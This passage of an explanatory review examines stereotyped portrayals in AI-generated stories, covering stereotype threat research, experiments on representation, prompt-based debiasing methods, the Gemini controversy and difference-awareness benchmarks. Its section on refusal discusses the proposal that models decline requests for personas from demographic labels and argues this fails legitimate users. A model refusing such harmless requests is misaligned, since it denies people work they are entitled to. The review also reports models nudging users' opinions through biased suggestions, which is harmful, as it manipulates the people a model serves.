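This is direct evidence of an effect on users, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed beforehand. But the experiment only measured what people wrote during one session, not whether the Indian participants thought differently about Diwali afterwards or wrote differently once the suggestions stopped.

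### Stereotype threat

Predictions that generated stories will harm students often rely on *stereotype threat*, the idea that people may perform worse when they fear confirming a negative stereotype about their group. In a 1995 study, the psychologists Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson gave Black and white students at Stanford a difficult verbal test. When the researchers described it as a measure of ability, the Black students did worse than white students with comparable earlier test scores, but the gap largely disappeared when they described it as a problem-solving exercise.

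Vassel and colleagues also cite two experiments in which the cue was a reminder of identity. In one, from 1999, Asian American women did better on a maths test after a reminder that they were Asian and worse after a reminder that they were women. In the other, from 2006, researchers flashed words at women too briefly for them to notice. The women expressed a preference for the arts over maths after words such as "lipstick", but not after words such as "razor".

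Larger studies have made these effects look less dependable. Carolyn Gibson and colleagues repeated the 1999 experiment in 2014 and found a significant effect only after excluding women who didn't know the stereotypes. In 2018, Paulette Flore and colleagues tested more than 2,000 Dutch secondary-school students, using methods and analysis they had set in advance. They found no overall effect of stereotype threat on girls' maths scores, and none among the girls the theory predicted would be most vulnerable. The Dutch study covered only gender and one age group, so it doesn't show that the effect never occurs. But it would be unwise to treat stereotype threat as an established consequence of any reminder of a stereotype.

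Even if the effect is real, the original experiments were very different from reading a generated story. Participants took a test immediately after the cue. A student who reads about Maria on Monday may have no test until Friday, may not identify with her, and may remember mainly that she passed in the end.

Based on the 1999 experiment, the theory also suggests that a flattering story, such as one about Priya the star engineer, might improve an Asian American girl's maths score. Vassel and colleagues instead expect such stories to cause distress, because research on the "model minority" stereotype suggests that students who don't meet the expectation feel singled out. Both could happen, since test scores and a feeling of belonging are different outcomes, which is also why a theory of test performance can't support every claim about psychological harm.

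Research on Native American mascots is closer to reading a story, because it measured the effects of seeing a portrayal. Stephanie Fryberg and colleagues reported in 2008 that Native American students had lower self-esteem, or described fewer ambitions, after seeing images such as a sports mascot or Disney's Pocahontas. Many of the students had positive associations with these images, so the findings fit the concern about complimentary stereotypes better than stereotype threat does. However, a famous mascot has a history, unlike an unknown character in a 100-word story.

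### What experiments on people can show

The image-search experiment by Wang, Bai and colleagues and the study of Irish people's reactions to generated pictures, both described earlier, mainly recorded hurt feelings. Neither shows whether reading generated stories changes how people think about a group.

Other experiments show that models can change users' opinions and decisions, at least on other subjects. Agarwal and colleagues cite one by Maurice Jakesch and others, in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, using a model whose suggestions favoured one side. Afterwards, the writers' own opinions had moved towards that side. Vassel and colleagues cite another, by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, in which people used a biased AI for a simulated medical task and kept repeating its errors after it was removed.

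Both experiments make it more plausible that stereotyped stories affect readers, but their participants were in a different situation from someone reading a story. The essay writers received repeated suggestions supporting an explicit opinion, and the people doing the medical task received advice on how to answer. Someone who reads a story about Maria gets no advice and no stated opinion about Latina students. The stereotype is only in the choice of which character struggles, and it may not be apparent from a single story.

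Readers outside the group could also cause harm. A teacher who reads many stories about struggling characters named Maria might come to expect less of a real student named Maria, whatever she thinks of the stories herself. Tests of stereotype threat can't detect this because they measure only the people the stereotype describes.

Researchers could test the effect on readers directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could take one story, swap the names of the tutor and the struggling student, and randomly assign readers to the two versions. Latina students could report how much they felt they belonged in the class, and teachers could rate the promise of a student with a Latina name who does not appear in the story. The experiment would need about 390 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

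Reading one story might have no measurable effect even if reading similar stories for a year did. To test this, researchers could give some classes a model's usual stories for a school year and give other classes stories with roles distributed evenly among social groups, then compare the students' and teachers' expectations at the end.

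## What has been tried to improve the portrayals

When a model leaves a group out, an obvious remedy is to make it write about that group more often. Some models already do this for women at work, but in *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) found many of the old stereotypes in how these models describe the women.

### More women, described in the same way

The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 for personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations. The prompts did not specify gender, so the researchers inferred it by counting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs." Women outnumbered men on average, even in most of the occupations that men dominate in the United States, though not in manual jobs such as plumber and carpenter. Women's share also exceeded the official figures in jobs that women dominate, so the models had not simply moved towards equal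 numbers. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 never portrayed nonbinary people, and GPT-4o-mini portrayed none in 35 of the 63 occupations.

Earlier models had linked more occupations with men, so Mickel and colleagues suspect that developers intervened. They can't confirm this because OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained GPT-4o-mini.

To compare the descriptions, they used a modified version of Marked Words to list the words that distinguished women's texts from men's in each occupation. They made similar lists from prompts that did state a gender, then used word embeddings to measure how close the lists were. The distance between two words is 1 minus their cosine similarity:

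d(A, B) = average distance from each word in A to the nearest word in B

score of A = d(A, list for stated women) − d(A, list for stated men)

Here A is a list of words from the prompts that left gender open. In an example with invented figures, A contains "empathetic" and "yoga". If their nearest words on the list from prompts that specified a woman are 0.1 and 0.3 away, the average distance is 0.2. If their nearest words on the list from prompts that specified a man are 0.5 and 0.7 away, the average is 0.6. The score is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and a negative score means that the words in A are closer to those for women.

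Women's lists tended to have negative scores and men's positive ones, and the difference was statistically significant in all three models. The scores show that the differences are of much the same kind whether or not the prompt mentions gender, which weakens the argument that the prompt is to blame for the stereotypes, at least for gender. They don't show how large the difference is in the texts themselves, because the lists include only words that distinguished women from men.

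Words about empathy, care, appearance, resilience, inspiration and advocacy distinguished women in more occupations than they did men, but words about family more often distinguished men. On average, the match with the stated-gender lists was closer in GPT-4o-mini than in the older GPT-3.5.

If a model keeps describing women in the same way, adding more women to its output also adds more stereotyped descriptions. For example, if it calls half of its women "empathetic", raising the number of women in 100 biographies from 30 to 60 raises the number called empathetic from 15 to 30. But the number not called empathetic also doubles, and an empathetic woman who writes software still contradicts the stereotype that programmers are men. Mickel and colleagues say their results are no reason to stop trying to reduce bias. They did not measure race, which is much harder to infer from a biography than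 gender.

Seth, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) studied religion and caste in GPT-4's output about India in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* Even when prompts encouraged diversity, dominant groups appeared far more often than their share of the population would warrant. Repeating the encouragement had limited and inconsistent effects.

### Telling the model not to stereotype

A user can also add an instruction about fairness to the prompt. *StereoTales* tested two such instructions on all 23 of its models, using a separate set of 3,555 prompts. One asked for "a focus on fairness and objectivity". The other told the model to make sure the story was unbiased and did not "propagate or rely on stereotypes". The table shows how many associations between traits the study found with each instruction.

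| Instruction | All associations found in at least two models | Harmful associations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 393 | 94 |
| Fairness and objectivity | 379 | 94 |
| No stereotypes | 327 | 81 |

An instruction forbidding stereotypes reduced the total number of associations by 17%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Harmful associations fell by 14%, which was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The drops were similar, so there is no sign that the instruction worked better on harmful associations than on harmless ones.

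Seventeen harmful associations appeared only when the prompt forbade stereotypes. These may be ordinary variation between runs rather than an effect of the instruction, because when the other two conditions are compared, each also has 17 associations that the other lacks.

The main text of *StereoTales* describes the fairness instruction as encouraging diverse and inclusive characters, but the printed wording doesn't mention diversity. The test therefore shows that a vague request for fairness made no measurable difference, but leaves open whether asking for diverse characters would help. A request to avoid one particular stereotype might also work better than a general ban, but users can only name the stereotypes they have noticed.

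### Giving a model its own explanations

Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, tried a more elaborate prompt called BAME. They asked a model for 24 stories about people in one occupational group, each with a stated gender and ethnicity, and counted the characters. They showed the model the counts and asked it to explain them. Then they asked for 24 new stories with "an equal and balanced proportion" of ethnicities, and of genders within each ethnicity, and told the model to take its explanation into account.

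For comparison, the researchers also tried an instruction to balance ethnicities and genders, without explanation. The experiment covered 25 occupational groups and used three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 Turbo), which produced 5,400 stories.

The target was an equal number of men and women, and a quarter of the characters from each of four ethnic categories. The researchers measured the gap between a batch and the target with the total variation distance:

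TVD = ½ Σ |actual share − target share|

If a batch of 24 characters has 10 Asian or Pacific Islander, 7 European, 4 African and 3 Hispanic characters, five would have to change category to reach the target of 6 each, so the TVD is 5/24, or about 21%. For GPT-4 Turbo, the TVD for ethnicity fell from 23.5% with the original prompt to 20.3% with BAME, a difference of less than one character per batch.

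Claude and Llama improved more than GPT-4 Turbo. With the plain instruction, the share of each combination of ethnicity and gender in Claude's stories ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 times its target. With BAME, the range narrowed to 0.7–1.3. Llama's range narrowed from 0.6–1.8 to 0.85–1.3, while GPT-4 Turbo's hardly changed.

On gender alone, the plain instruction did better than BAME in two of the three models. The table gives the percentage of occupational groups for which a model wrote exactly 12 women and 12 men.

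| Model | Original prompt | Plain instruction | BAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 | 32% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

It is also unclear whether the explanations caused the improvements. Unlike the plain instruction, the BAME prompt included a request for balanced genders "within each ethnicity", which alone could have improved the combinations. Dimgba and colleagues stress that the explanations never contradicted the models' output, but the models had just been given the counts they were explaining. A better control would include the same request but omit the explanation or replace it with an irrelevant one.

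The method suits someone who wants a batch of stories, because a model that writes 24 at once can balance them against each other. However, most of the stories were only one to three sentences long. The method doesn't help a teacher who asks for a single story, because there are no other characters to balance against the one it produces.

Better representation figures did not always come with less stereotyped portrayals. In Llama's sample stories about food workers, written with BAME, an African American chef serves fried chicken and waffles in a soul food restaurant, a Mexican-American baker makes empanadas, and a Nigerian caterer shares the secrets of her jollof rice. Claude's samples are less predictable, with a Hispanic bartender who explains the history of cocktails and an Asian woman who makes sugar sculptures. Some of Claude's wording for Asian and Pacific Islander characters also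 changed, from "patient" and "explained", which were common in the original stories, to "led" and "optimized", which were common with BAME.

The right target for representation is debatable. Dimgba and colleagues chose equal shares for each group so that under-represented groups would be more visible. Shieh and colleagues instead compared each group's share of characters with its share of the US population. By their measure, American stories in which only a quarter of the characters were white would under-represent white people, because the ratio of the two shares would be about 0.42.

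### Refusing the request

Cheng and colleagues suggested studying a more drastic remedy: having a model decline to write a persona from a demographic label. They reason that a model given only the label "an Asian woman" can describe her only by generalising about Asian women. Refusing would at least make that problem visible to the user. But in the early version of ChatGPT they tested, refusals blocked only one way of asking and didn't change how the model portrayed anyone.

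Refusal also fails people with good reasons to ask, such as a novelist who wants help with a Latina detective or a lesbian reader who wants a love story about women like her. As Devinney and colleagues argued about Llama 2, refusing a harmless request treats the identity as taboo. Refusal could also make omission worse, because the model would still write characters whose identity the user left open, and those characters are disproportionately white and straight.

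A less drastic option is for the model to ask what the character does for a living or what happens in the story, since portraits are generic partly because the model has nothing else to write about. It could also offer several versions to choose from. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) point to translation software that gives both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence with no gender. They favour this kind of intervention for creative writing about characters because it makes the user decide. Offering three Latina detectives would be more useful than refusing, provided that they really were different.

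### Letting communities decide what to measure

Every remedy so far depends on somebody's choice of what to count. For *TALES*, readers in India made part of that choice themselves.

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) proposes a general framework in which users, evaluators and affected communities specify which differences between texts matter to them and how to score each one. Researchers would then use the scores to work out what a model treats as normal and how far each text departs from it.

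Rios-Sialer prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a love story about a nurse. When nothing indicated the nurse's gender, the stories were typically about a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening made the nurse a man, more of the couples were same-sex. Even after the words "nurse and his partner", the model sometimes continued the story so that the nurse was a woman.

This example shows a problem with correcting one trait at a time. If a developer made half of all fictional nurses men, the stories would pass a test that scored only gender, but they would also link male nurses with being gay, which is another stereotype.

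The framework is a way of measuring, and Rios-Sialer leaves it to later work to find ways of making the texts more varied. The framework also doesn't settle what to do when members of a community disagree.

### The dispute over correction

Some critics think developers overcorrect. In February 2024, Google apologised for its Gemini image generator and paused it. The generator had produced people who looked Black, Asian or Indigenous when users asked for a portrait of one of America's Founding Fathers, and it had also produced racially diverse Nazis. Mickel and colleagues suggest that this may have come from an attempt to change who appears in images without regard for context.

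In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which cites altered images of the Founding Fathers. The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The White House budget office issued guidance on it for agencies in December 2025. The order concerns government purchases, so it doesn't directly restrict what companies offer other customers.

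One argument for this position is that someone who asks for a picture of the Founding Fathers wants to know what they looked like, and a diverse group misinforms them. Another is that a few companies would be applying their own political values to text that very large numbers of people read, often without disclosing how. Cheng and colleagues and Mickel and colleagues, who want less bias in portrayals, also want developers to disclose their methods.

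A deeper objection is that "harm" is a political judgement presented as a measurement. The definition used by Corvi and colleagues depends on harmful social hierarchies, so anyone applying it must first decide which hierarchies exist and which are harmful. People who decide differently will find different harms in the same story. *StereoTales* accepts a version of this point. It treats its British panel's ratings as one possible reference and says that developers may legitimately choose another.

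*More of the Same*, for example, counts words about excellence and academic achievement among the harmful patterns in women's biographies, because some sociologists argue that such words support a "meritocracy myth", in which success comes mainly from individual effort. A reader who thinks effort does matter could reasonably see a biography that praises a woman's excellent research as an improvement on one that praises her looks. Mickel and colleagues object partly because men get these words less often, but that difference doesn't show that the words harm women.

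Those who favour changing the model reply that leaving it alone isn't neutral, because developers choose the training text, the raters and the answers they reward, and all of these affect the characters. A nurse in a story is invented, so a model that makes nurses women by default isn't reporting a fact about that nurse. If the default is a stereotype, developers who decline to change it are also making a choice.

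The objection about political judgement is also much stronger against some findings than others. In the classroom stories that Shieh and colleagues collected, for example, characters called Maria were nearly always the struggling student. Someone who believes that race should make no difference has as much reason to object to this as someone who wants to correct historical injustice. They might still disagree about the remedy, since the first may want the model to ignore ethnicity when it assigns roles and the second may want more Latina star students.

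### When groups should be treated differently

Wang and colleagues argue that much fairness research defines fairness only as treating every group alike. Of the 37 earlier tests they reviewed, 32 used this definition. They think it helps to explain failures such as Gemini's images, or Claude's claim that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. A model that avoids prejudice may still need to recognise real differences between groups.

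The test consists of eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half of the questions, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. Some sets are *descriptive*, meaning that facts or law settle the answer. For example, a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews. Other sets are *normative* because the answer depends on values, such as whether a white American should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

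Two scores measure the results:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / all questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made when the groups should be treated the same)

Suppose a model correctly distinguishes between groups in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for it, and wrongly does so in 200 of the 1,000 that don't. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. A model that always drew a distinction, and always picked the right group when one was needed, would score 1 on difference awareness but 0.5 on contextual awareness.

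Among ten models tested in late 2024, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 scored at least 0.95 on established fairness tests but seldom exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness.

Wang and colleagues then added four debiasing instructions from earlier research to the prompts of three of the larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. For instance, one model's answer changed from the correct one, that women were over-represented in an occupation, to the claim that neither sex was. One such instruction is almost the same as the ban on stereotypes that reduced associations in *StereoTales*. An instruction that makes stories a little less stereotyped could therefore also make a model less accurate about real differences between groups, though no experiment covered here has shown both effects in the same model.

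By contrast, instructions that encouraged models to recognise differences raised difference awareness but also led models to distinguish between groups when they shouldn't have.

Separating descriptive from normative questions clarifies part of the political dispute. Wang and colleagues agree with critics of "woke AI" that Gemini's depiction of the Founding Fathers was a mistake, because what those men looked like is a matter of historical record. The two sides are likely to disagree over the normative questions. One asks whether there should be a greater effort to recruit management analysts from among Black Americans, white Americans or neither, and the answer marked correct is Black Americans. An opponent of affirmative action would get this question wrong because they disagree with the policy, even if they understood the facts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people may reject the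 values behind a set of questions, and advise against averaging scores across sets.

Most generated stories fit neither category. When a user asks for a story about a nurse, it's unclear whether the nurse should be typical of real nurses or of a world the user would prefer. Wang and colleagues left such tasks out of their tests for this reason, so their results don't show how a debiasing instruction would change a character.

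### Deciding first whether identity matters

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, think that models can often recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is easier. They have the model first decide whether the situation justifies treating the groups differently, then answer the question based on that decision.

The two-step method was tested on the four normative sets with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. It had the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, even though one rival method gave the model a pair of examples from the same set. Difference awareness doesn't penalise unjustified distinctions, and the correct answers are still those that Wang and colleagues chose. Splitting the task also moved some errors to the first step, and correcting that step did not always improve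 the final answer.

In some of the models, Zhang and colleagues also found the artificial neurons whose activity changed most when the first decision changed, and switched off 100 of them in each layer. Switching off those linked to recognising differences lowered difference awareness by 17% on average. Switching off those linked to equal treatment lowered the equal-treatment score by 35%. Switching off the same number of random neurons did much less. This is evidence that these neurons influence the models' answers, but the questions were multiple-choice and about affirmative action, and answering them is very different from inventing a character.

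Researchers could adapt the two-step method to fiction. The model would first decide whether the character's identity matters to the requested plot, then write the story. For a Latina accountant facing a tax audit, the answer would usually be no, and readers could judge whether the story spent less time on her heritage than one written in a single step. The same readers should see stories in which identity does matter, such as one about coming out to a parent, to check that the model had not learned to avoid the subject.
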